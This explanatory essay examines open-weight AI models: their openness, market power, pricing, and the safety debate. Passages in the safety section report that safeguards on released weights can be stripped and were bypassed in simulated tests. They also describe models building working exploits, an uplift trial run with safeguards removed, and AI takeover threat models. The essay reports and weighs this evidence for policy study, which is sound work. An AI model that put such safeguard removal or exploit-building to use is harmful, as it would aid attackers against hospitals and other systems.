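Outsiders' work does return in other forms, as training methods, tests, datasets and tools that developers use to build later models. For example, the Ai2 developer credited outside research on glitch tokens with improving Ai2's models. But nothing obliges a company to share what it makes from such work. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) warn in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that volunteers who think they are building shared infrastructure may be helping the labs that train closed models.

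They also point out that a closed lab sees how millions of people use its model and can train the next one on their questions and ratings. When hundreds of companies each run their own copy of an open model, that information stays in hundreds of separate places, in part because keeping it private means not pooling it.

Open source software and leading AI models also differ in who can contribute. Anyone can propose a change to an open source program and build a reputation that way. Nobel and colleagues write that people who want to work on a leading model usually have to be hired by one of a few companies, and often have to move to America. Low-paid contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines rate many of the answers used in training but have no say in the model's design.

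Companies have shaped open source software for a long time, so model weights should not be compared with an imaginary past in which volunteers ran everything. In a 2020 survey of open source contributors that Nobel and colleagues cite, 48.7% said their employers paid them to contribute. Google published Android's code but kept control of its development. Linux still improved while companies were involved in open source.

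When a company restricts the licence of open source software, users can keep developing the last open version themselves, a protection that users of open-weight models mostly lack. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a popular database program, adopted a more restrictive licence. Within about two weeks, former contributors had started developing the last open version under a new name, Valkey, with the support of the Linux Foundation. People who had built on Llama couldn't do the same when Meta closed Muse Spark, because they didn't have the data and training process to make the next model.

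Foundations help govern many large open source projects. The Apache Software Foundation's board, for example, manages money and trademarks, while separate committees make the technical decisions. AI companies have also given projects to foundations. Meta handed over PyTorch, a toolkit for building models, in 2022. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed to a new Agentic AI Foundation. Nobel and colleagues observe that these companies designed the projects first and then looked for a foundation, whereas older foundations usually grew out of existing communities. The companies donated software and standards for use with models, but not the models themselves.

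A community can run a large training project, as volunteers in the BigScience project did in 2022 when they trained the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer. But few people use the models that are most like open source software. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month from Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2-7B, whose makers had published more than Meta had. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one company may download a file many times.

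### Openness by component

In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel and colleagues argue that lawmakers should stop asking whether a model is open or closed. They divide an AI system into eight components:

- computing power, including electricity
- training data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to each user's request
- safety controls and records of use
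- the application around the model
- the people who build it

The parts of an AI system, such as its weights, training data and system prompts, can each be more or less open, which the article calls "differential openness". DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, while Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but publishes its system prompts, so neither company is more open than the other in every respect.

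Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma give several reasons why it is misleading to classify AI as simply open or closed. Source code was the most important component of software, so a government could fairly measure openness by access to it. AI has many important components, and different companies control them. The components also affect one another, since a published model that runs only on scarce chips is of little use to someone who can't get the chips. And if a government treats openness as all or nothing, fear of one part may lead it to consider banning the whole. If it treated the components separately, it could instead require any company that sells AI to it to publish documentation and use standard interfaces, even if the weights stay private.

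They also reject the belief that openness is good in itself, which they trace to the software movement. They think openness can be good or bad, depending on what a developer opens, how far, and for what purpose. This is close to the mildest form of the ideology charge. Someone like Stallman would reply that users' freedom is itself a purpose, not merely a means to cheaper or safer products.

The component view is an improvement for most questions, including whether scientists can study a model and whether a customer can change suppliers. It helps less with the most disputed question, which is whether to let anyone download the full weights. There, lawmakers face something close to a choice between open and closed. A developer can publish half its training data or let selected researchers see its logs, but it can't take back the full weights once it has let anyone download them. Nobel and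 colleagues themselves call the spread of weights the most acute safety risk for this reason.

### What carries over

The table compares what people can do with open source software, with weights alone and with a fully open model.

| Property | Open source software | Weights alone | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it privately and keeping it | Yes | Carries over fully, with the right hardware | Carries over fully, with the right hardware |
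| Reading it to learn why it does something | Yes, with skill and time | Hardly carries over; people must experiment | Carries over partly; people can also search the data |
| Modifying it | Any part | Carries over partly, mainly through fine-tuning | Carries over almost fully, but large changes need costly retraining |
| Rebuilding it | Yes, sometimes exactly | Does not carry over | Carries over partly; the result is similar, not identical |
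| Finding faults through many testers | Yes, if people look | Carries over partly | Carries over partly, with more to inspect |
| Fixing faults that hurt its users | Yes, if they install the fix | Carries over partly, through further training | Carries over partly, with deeper repairs possible |
| Recalling a dangerous ability | No; nobody can recall a published attack tool | No | No |
| Contributing improvements to the next version | Yes, if maintainers accept them | Carries over partly, as methods and data | Carries over partly, with more for outsiders to build on |
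| Continuing without the original developer | Yes | Carries over partly; people can adapt the old model | Carries over for those who can pay for training |
| Community government | Common, though companies often dominate | Rarely carries over | Carries over in a few projects, such as BLOOM |

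## Do open weights spread power, or does the word "open" only suggest it?

Howard and Konwinski support open models partly because they fear that a few companies will control AI. Some critics share this fear but think that open weights do little about it. They argue that the largest technology companies get their power from chips, data and customers, so these companies can give away weights and lose little, while the word "open" suggests that they have given up much more. The evidence so far suggests that open weights have helped the buyers of AI, who get cheaper models and more suppliers to choose from, but have done little to weaken the companies that own the computers.

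### What stays in a few hands

The best-known version of this argument began as a working paper by Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), *Open (For Business)*. It appeared in Nature in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Whittaker is the president of Signal, the private messaging app.

The three accept that openness can provide transparency, reuse and extension, since outsiders can inspect what a developer publishes, run the model and train it further. They then ask who has each of the other things a company needs to build and sell AI.

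Suppose a start-up in Nairobi downloads a strong open model so it can sell an AI maths tutor. The weights are free, but to serve a million pupils it has to rent computing power, probably on Nvidia's chips and from one of a few large cloud companies. It adapts the model with PyTorch, a toolkit that used to belong to Meta and whose design still suits the companies that shaped it. It reaches most of its pupils through Apple's and Google's app stores. If it later wants to train its own model, it needs far more data than it has, and many people to write and rate answers.

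Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone leaves all this concentration in place, and that large companies often use talk of openness to strengthen their position. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, but few advocates need to. Howard's argument requires only that power would be more concentrated without open weights. Compared with a rival that rents a closed model, the start-up has one fewer supplier that can raise prices or close its account. The second conclusion is much harder to show, because it needs evidence that laws or investment would have been different if companies had used another word.

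In *Open Source*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, Whittaker (2026) calls open-source AI "narrative arbitrage". Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Like Marcus, Whittaker thinks AI companies are trading on the reputation of open source software without offering all its benefits. The missing benefit that matters most here is decentralised power, which open source software arguably did bring.

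Whittaker still sees some value in open models. She says reusing a model can be useful, running it on one's own machines may be necessary for confidentiality, and being able to examine and extend the training data is "very useful". Signal uses a small open-source model that finds faces in photos so users can blur them, and the photos never leave the phone. Whittaker says large language models are too big to run on a phone. That is too sweeping, because Google designs some of its open Gemma models for phones, though Gladstein admits models of that size are too weak for the assistants activists need.

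Whittaker also says the word "open" appeals to governments outside America and China because they worry about depending on those two countries, and a politician who embraces "openness" appears to have an answer without having to confront anyone. This may well be true of some politicians, but downloaded weights do give a government partial independence.

### Measuring openwashing

A company is openwashing when it calls a model "open" to gain the reputation of open source while withholding what the term normally requires. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, have been grading what companies withhold, starting with *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), which compared supposedly open alternatives to OpenAI's chatbot.

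*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) judges each system on 14 criteria, including whether the developer has published the training data, code and weights, how well it documents them, and what the licence allows. A system scores 1 on a criterion if it is open, 0.5 if it is partly open and 0 if it is closed, and every judgement links to public evidence. If a developer publishes the weights of its base model and finished chatbot under an open licence, but nothing else, the system scores at most 3 out of 14. Someone who checked only for weights or a licence would call the same system open.

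Their main example compares two systems that their makers called open source. BloomZ, a chatbot based on the volunteers' BLOOM model, came with its training code, detailed descriptions of its data and several peer-reviewed papers, including one on its carbon footprint. Meta's Llama 2 came with scripts for running it and a statement that its training text was "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Users had to fill in a form to get its weights.

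Liesenfeld and Dingemanse graded 40 text generators and six image generators for openness. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little beyond weights, and every large commercial developer in the survey (Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral) was in the lower ranks. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open.

These scores measure how well outsiders can scrutinise a system, not how much power its release transfers. All 14 points count equally, so a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the weights. That suits a scientist, but the start-up in Nairobi would give almost all the marks to the weights and the licence, and would prefer a strong model with a low score to BloomZ. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other weightings may suit other purposes.

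In 2025 the leaderboard became the European Open Source AI Index. When Mistral released its Mistral 3 models that December, it published the weights but not the training data, although it had recently signed a letter in favour of open data. Liesenfeld (2025) called this openwashing. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores Mistral zero on disclosure of how it acquires data, and quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

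By April 2026, the index that Liesenfeld helps run ranked Olmo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss public project, among its top four text models. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 were all in the lower half, and Qwen was sixth from the bottom of more than 120. So most of the models that people praise for challenging the closed labs come from developers who disclose little about how they built them.

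Developers' disclosure doesn't seem to be improving. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases on 24 yes-or-no questions about how the developer trained the base model. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19, and none gave access to the training code. The other 14, which outsiders could reproduce, averaged 16.07. Part of that difference comes from the grouping itself, because Islam and Zaman sorted the releases partly by whether they came with code and data. From one release to the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3.

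Users have also moved towards models that disclose less. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Models whose makers disclosed available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022, but only 39% by 2025. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse fear that large companies take attention and money away from smaller projects that publish everything. The download figures are consistent with that, but also with people choosing the more capable model.

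Accurate labels would end the openwashing, but they would not answer Widder and colleagues' argument. Although Moonshot already correctly calls K3 "open weight", the start-up in Nairobi would still have to rent the chips.

### What the label earns in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to call their models "open". A company that offers a general-purpose model must normally keep detailed technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, working from a February 2024 draft, noticed that a company releasing its model under a free and open licence would only have to publish the summary. They predicted heavy lobbying over what counts as a "sufficiently detailed" summary.

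The final Act kept this exemption. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code. DeepSeek's R1 could pass this test although it fails the Open Source Initiative's definition, and Ai2 gets no further relief for publishing everything about Olmo. A developer that wants lighter paperwork has no reason to publish more than the exemption requires, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared.

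The "open" label brings less legal benefit than it seems to for the companies that critics worry about most. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that developers of open models face further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which probably covers most of the strongest models. Moonshot's K3 licence would also have difficulty qualifying because it sets a revenue limit for hosts. The label most helps developers of mid-sized models with permissive licences.

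### Prices and changing supplier

Advocates can reply that open weights transfer power to customers, whatever people call them. When anyone may host a model, a host that charges much more than the cost of renting the chips will lose customers to others offering the same model. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) by Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank.

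Prices have fallen fast since then, though open weights are only part of the reason. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used data from OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by changing one line of code. They found that the price of a given level of ability fell by about 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Almost all of the drop came from new models that offered more for the money. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and rivals' list prices barely moved even when DeepSeek arrived. Customers therefore mostly saved money only by switching models.

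Zhang and colleagues don't separate the effect of open models from that of closed newcomers, which can also be cheap. Taboga lists what it cost in July 2026 to run several models through the same large set of tests. Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, was the cheapest at about $640. GLM-5.2 cost $712, Kimi K3 $2,437 and Anthropic's Fable 5 $5,631. So open weights aren't necessary for a low price and don't guarantee one.

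Open weights protect customers better when a supplier changes its terms. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and anyone who objected had to change models and retest everything. A customer using an open model can often keep it and change only the host, if the licence allows other hosts. Some customers have left closed labs altogether. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

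In mid-2025 such moves still seemed rare. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, the economist Frank Nagle reports that closed models had about 80% of the usage on OpenRouter and 96% of the revenue. They kept that lead although open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. A year later the shares of usage looked very different. Taboga estimates the number of tokens that OpenRouter handled in three separate weeks:

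| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Share of the four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs lost most of their share while their own usage grew nearly fortyfold, so they lost ground without losing business. They probably kept more of the money than of the tokens, too. If closed models have a share s of the tokens, then:

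closed share of revenue = s × closed price ÷ (s × closed price + (1 − s) × open price)

In the 2025 data, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 80% of tokens would receive 97% of spending, close to the 96% that Nagle reports. With 23% of tokens, they would still receive 71%. The second figure is rough because prices have changed and some of the other 77% of tokens went to closed models from smaller companies.

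OpenRouter's data also overstates how freely customers switch. Its users are mostly programmers who want to be able to switch, and it doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT directly. The figures are good evidence that open weights give bargaining power to customers who can leave, but they provide little evidence about customers who can't.

### Who gained from the closed labs' lost share

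Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal firms score 0.1. Suppose three closed labs share the market for models equally, and all of them use chips from one company. The score is 0.33 for models and 1 for chips. If five makers of open models that use the same company's chips then take half the market in equal parts, the score for models falls to 0.13 (3 × (1/6)² + 5 × (1/10)²), but the score for chips is still 1. An advocate would be right that the market for models had become less concentrated, and a critic would be right that the market for chips had not.

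The market for open models seems to have become less concentrated. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that the share going to developers outside the top 20 later grew from 20% to more than half, even after crediting downloads of adapted models to whoever made the original. Many groups now compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. These groups influence which models people run, but most could not train the original models.

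The strongest evidence against Widder and colleagues comes from China. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Moonshot was a start-up, yet both built models close to the best American ones without owning a search engine, a social network or a large cloud business. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. This shows that newcomers can still build leading models, and that the large American companies don't control who builds them.

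The use of open-weight models is only weak evidence that power has spread widely. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of research papers that relied on a single family of models in 2026 used an open-weight one, and half of those used Alibaba's Qwen. The study describes this as a shift towards Chinese models rather than a general move towards open science. Longpre and colleagues also warn that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new consolidation. Programmers' choices look more varied. *State of AI* (2026) found that two DeepSeek models had over half of open models' traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter. Countries outside America and China now have more models to choose from, though most of the strong ones still come from those two countries.

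Open releases may hurt small model makers more than giants, judging by share prices. Over two trading days around the unveiling of Kimi K3, shares fell by 35.1% at Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, and by 17.1% at MiniMax, though both companies publish open weights themselves. Alphabet fell by 6.5%, Nvidia by 4.6% and Alibaba by only 0.7%. Taboga attributes the difference to customers buying a whole service, including software tools, computing capacity, support and a supplier they can sue, which large companies can sell whichever model is best. Taboga therefore expects open weights to move profits around the industry rather than eliminate them. The share prices are weak evidence for this, because chip stocks were already falling and the war between America and Iran flared up again in the same days.

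Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, while open models were spreading quickly. That doesn't show that open weights made Nvidia stronger, because closed labs were buying chips too, but it doesn't suggest that they weakened its dominance in computing either. These figures also don't measure who controls app stores, how much the people who rate models' answers earn, or who decides what the next model will be like.

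Some advocates have adjusted their case accordingly. Lambert predicts at Interconnects that open models will create more total value than the closed labs, and that many companies will share the revenue, but he doesn't estimate how much of it will go to the companies that sell the chips. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that the central question is "owning versus renting", not open versus closed. By that test, the start-up in Nairobi owns its model, unlike a customer of OpenAI, but rents nearly everything else.

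## Why do safety critics call open release naive, and what do advocates answer?

Safety critics call open release naive because a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back, and because they think a few attackers with such a model can do more harm than many defenders can prevent. Advocates reply that critics rarely show what a published model adds to the tools attackers already have. For years both sides relied mainly on analogies. In 2026 open models became good at hacking, and evidence since then supports the critics' claims about what these models can do, but how much extra harm the models cause is less clear.

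### The early argument and its mistake

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they said they would share its work with everyone. Musk and Altman, its co-chairs, expected that many AIs, used by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor. Within a week, Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that they were assuming humans could control a superhuman AI at all.

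Alexander imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If they start level, Dr. Amoral wins by skipping the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and build a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes each advance, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the remaining safety work and switch the AI on.

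The argument depends on two assumptions, both of which Alexander stated. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks, leaving no time for many AIs to balance one another. The other is that such an AI is hard to control. Alexander wrote that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would usefully stop anyone from monopolising AI. But he thought monopoly a much smaller danger than extinction, partly because governments restrain companies that grow too powerful. This would do little to reassure people who fear what a government would do with AI.

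The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the question more cautiously in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected published code and research to do good in the short term, and worried about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. Suppose a team needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can afford them if its nearest rival is a year behind, but if everyone works from the same published research, the rival may be only weeks behind. A larger field is also more likely to include a team that won't wait. If each of n teams has an independent chance q of going ahead without safeguards:

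chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5%, the chance is 23% for five teams and 92% for fifty.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same published design might share the same flaw. But he thought openness also makes a small group less likely to control the future, so he didn't conclude that it was bad overall. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) reports that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness for much the same reason.

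In August 2026 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". He said they had wrongly pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who had it run a leading lab. At least one person, Bill Hibbard, had raised the problem at the time. His reply to Alexander's first essay, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), stressed how much computing the first human-level AI would need. Sutskever also described a villain with plenty of hardware in his 2016 email to Musk, which Willison reposted.

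Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can use it and fine-tune it, but can't build its successor without a lot of chips and data. The race argument therefore applies much less to published weights than to published research, which was Bostrom's subject. It would apply to weights too if models could do most AI research, because anyone with enough chips could then use a published model to develop a better one. Howard makes a similar prediction, but uses it to argue that restricting access would concentrate power.

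### The argument today

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Hinton argues that few countries have the bomb because its material is hard to get, and that weights are the equivalent for AI because training a large model costs far more than adapting one. His point about cost is fair, but unlike plutonium, the weights an attacker could use are also useful to a hospital.

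Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has long maintained that open models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. (Mowshowitz also calls their supporters tribal, which is a separate charge.) Put as premises, the critics' argument is roughly this:

1. A developer cannot undo a release.
2. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. The developer cannot see what those people do with the model, so it can't cut off an attacker.
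4. Some abilities help attackers more than defenders.
5. Publishing a model with such an ability therefore gives attackers an advantage that nobody can take away.

Few advocates dispute the first three premises, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter concede the first. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, accepted the second when it assessed GLM-5.2 that month.

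But removing dangerous material from a model's training data can partly fix this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere filtered out texts about dangerous biology. The resulting model knew little about the subject but did about as well on other things as it would have without the filtering. It was also much harder to teach the missing knowledge to this model than to one with ordinary safeguards. The approach is less promising for hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge as hackers.

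The main dispute is therefore over the fourth premise. The argument also doesn't show that attackers lacked the ability before the release, and if they already had it, the release gives them no advantage.

### Amodei's reply to the letter

Amodei answered the July letter within days in a statement that Anthropic published.

| Subject | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access and competition | Open weights widen both | Agrees, at least for some uses |
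| Restrictions | No "premature restrictions" | No ban, but compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Safeguards | Open models may prove safer because more people can test them | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders need models as good as the attackers' | Broad access may help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Distillation | A normal technique; narrow laws should deal with abuses | Governments should stop it on an industrial scale, through targeted laws |

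Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He pointed out that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States. That risk doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army.

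Amodei's second concern is misuse. In biology, he worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic weapon. Defending against such a weapon would take years, even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. He says testing before release should settle such questions, and that the signatories "assumed in advance" the answers.

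Amodei is slightly unfair to the signatories. He objects to the claim that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories wrote only that open models may prove safer. Testing also can't settle as much as he suggests. A laboratory can measure whether a model builds a working attack, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more, because that depends on how quickly thousands of organisations repair their systems.

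A closed lab that fails a test can add filters and try again, while the maker of an open model may have no remedy except to keep the weights private. Alexander found Amodei's position ambiguous for this reason, since the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Compulsory testing could then have much the same effect as banning the strongest open models case by case.

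### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues addressed the missing step in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

To estimate it, they ask six questions:

- Who would attack whom, and how?
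- How much harm do such attacks already do?
- What defences already exist?
- What evidence is there that the open model adds to the harm?
- How easily can people defend themselves against the addition?
- What does the estimate assume, and how uncertain is it?

The 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including phishing, hacking and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technologies.

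The result depends heavily on what a new open model is compared with. A critic may compare it with a world that has no AI, while an advocate compares it with last month's open model. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 10%, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the expected harm by about 2.6.

If a rival will publish an equally good model next month, a lab that holds back on its own prevents only a month's worth of harm. A rule that bound every lab could prevent much more, but Amodei says it would have to be global and include China.

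### Hacking

A criminal gang may want to break into hospitals but have nobody who can write an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything comparable.

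That head start lasted less than five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A researcher who spoke to Baptista and Chen knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

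Anthropic's researchers reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits unaided (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers judged that this significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but added that defenders could benefit too. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance.

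Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its judgement needs to be checked against others'. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, which is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones.

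GLM-5.3 therefore gives the gang much more help than the previous open model did, but a smaller advantage over everything else criminals can use. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) includes the argument that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. But the gang has no such researchers, and attackers without the skill to find bugs themselves gain the most from these models.

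Lambert answered Anthropic on 6 October. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and the model was roughly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos, but nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The absence of publicly attributed attacks is some evidence that there was no wave of them, but not much. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own machines. Suppose a wave of attacks had a one in five chance of leading to a public attribution within that time. Hearing of none would then multiply the odds that there was no wave by only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

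Later that month, people began to speak of a "Black October" after the run of serious vulnerabilities that had led Lambert to ask whether he had been wrong. Lambert accepted that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, but thought the strain on emergency teams looked like "the system working". On a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), he and Florian Brand also discussed what would change their minds. The vulnerabilities alone are poor evidence for either side, because a defender's search can reveal a flaw just as an attack can.

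An attacker who already has the skill can still gain from a model that works faster. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack machines that don't have the fix yet. Suppose half of the remaining machines install it every ten days. After t days:

share of machines still exposed = (1/2)^(t/10)

*Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) argues that AI is widening attackers' lead by speeding up exploit development, because defenders have to get budgets and approvals before they can change their systems and attackers don't. When an attacker needs 30 days to build an exploit, 12.5% of the machines are still exposed once it is ready, compared with 93% when a model builds it in one day, even if the attacker has discovered nothing new.

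Defenders can use the same weights as attackers. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai launched a service that searches code for flaws, which *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says could help companies that want a cheaper way to find them. A small software company that couldn't get access to Mythos could find its flaws before an attacker does. But finding a flaw doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed the fix. The signatories are right that defenders need good models, but that doesn't show that defenders gain as much from a release as attackers do.

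### Biological weapons

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper in favour of restricting some future open models. 1a3orn concluded that none was good evidence for the paper's case. Most led back to one exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show what the chatbots added. The best of the remaining evidence was Anthropic's account of its own tests, whose data outsiders couldn't see.

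The audit showed that the cited evidence was weak, but it did not show that the danger was small. Seger, the policy paper's lead author, has since said that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to an October 2026 Newsroom America article.

Anthropic has since run trials with the missing comparison. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude with its safeguards removed. In the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, plans written with Claude scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for plans written with the internet alone. The trial measures marginal risk directly, but only for planning.

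A larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested 153 beginners on real laboratory work. About 5% of those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, and so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a modest benefit.

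GLM-5.2, an open model that is now free to download, is probably at least as capable as the model in Anthropic's 2025 trial. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found it only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither trial shows whether GLM-5.2 would help an amateur in a laboratory.

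Some safety researchers accept that the danger is large but still hesitate to oppose release. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that publishing a model able to give amateurs substantial help with biological weapons would cause many deaths in expectation. Greenblatt added that release could also reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because outside researchers could study the model and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. Greenblatt thought the case against release would become much stronger once models could greatly speed up AI research.

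### Waiting for a warning

Alexander doubts that open weights will prove sustainable in the long run, but he is neutral about restricting them now, partly for political reasons. People resist making sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then overreact once a small one has happened, so he would push for action in advance only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He doesn't think hacking is such a case, because he expects governments to act after some billions of dollars of damage.

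Alexander thinks bioterrorism probably fails that test too. Of the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median killed no one. AI will also make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to cause a panic and a ban before a large one can happen.

The strongest objection, as Alexander admits, is that attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so there may be no small attack in between. If attempts happen at random, λ times a year on average, and the period in between lasts T years:

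chance of no warning = e^(−λT)

Over a one-year period, the chance of no warning is 61% with one attempt every two years and 5% with three attempts a year. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would help his argument, but nobody knows by how much. A ban would also come too late for the model used in the attack and any others already published, since people would keep their copies.

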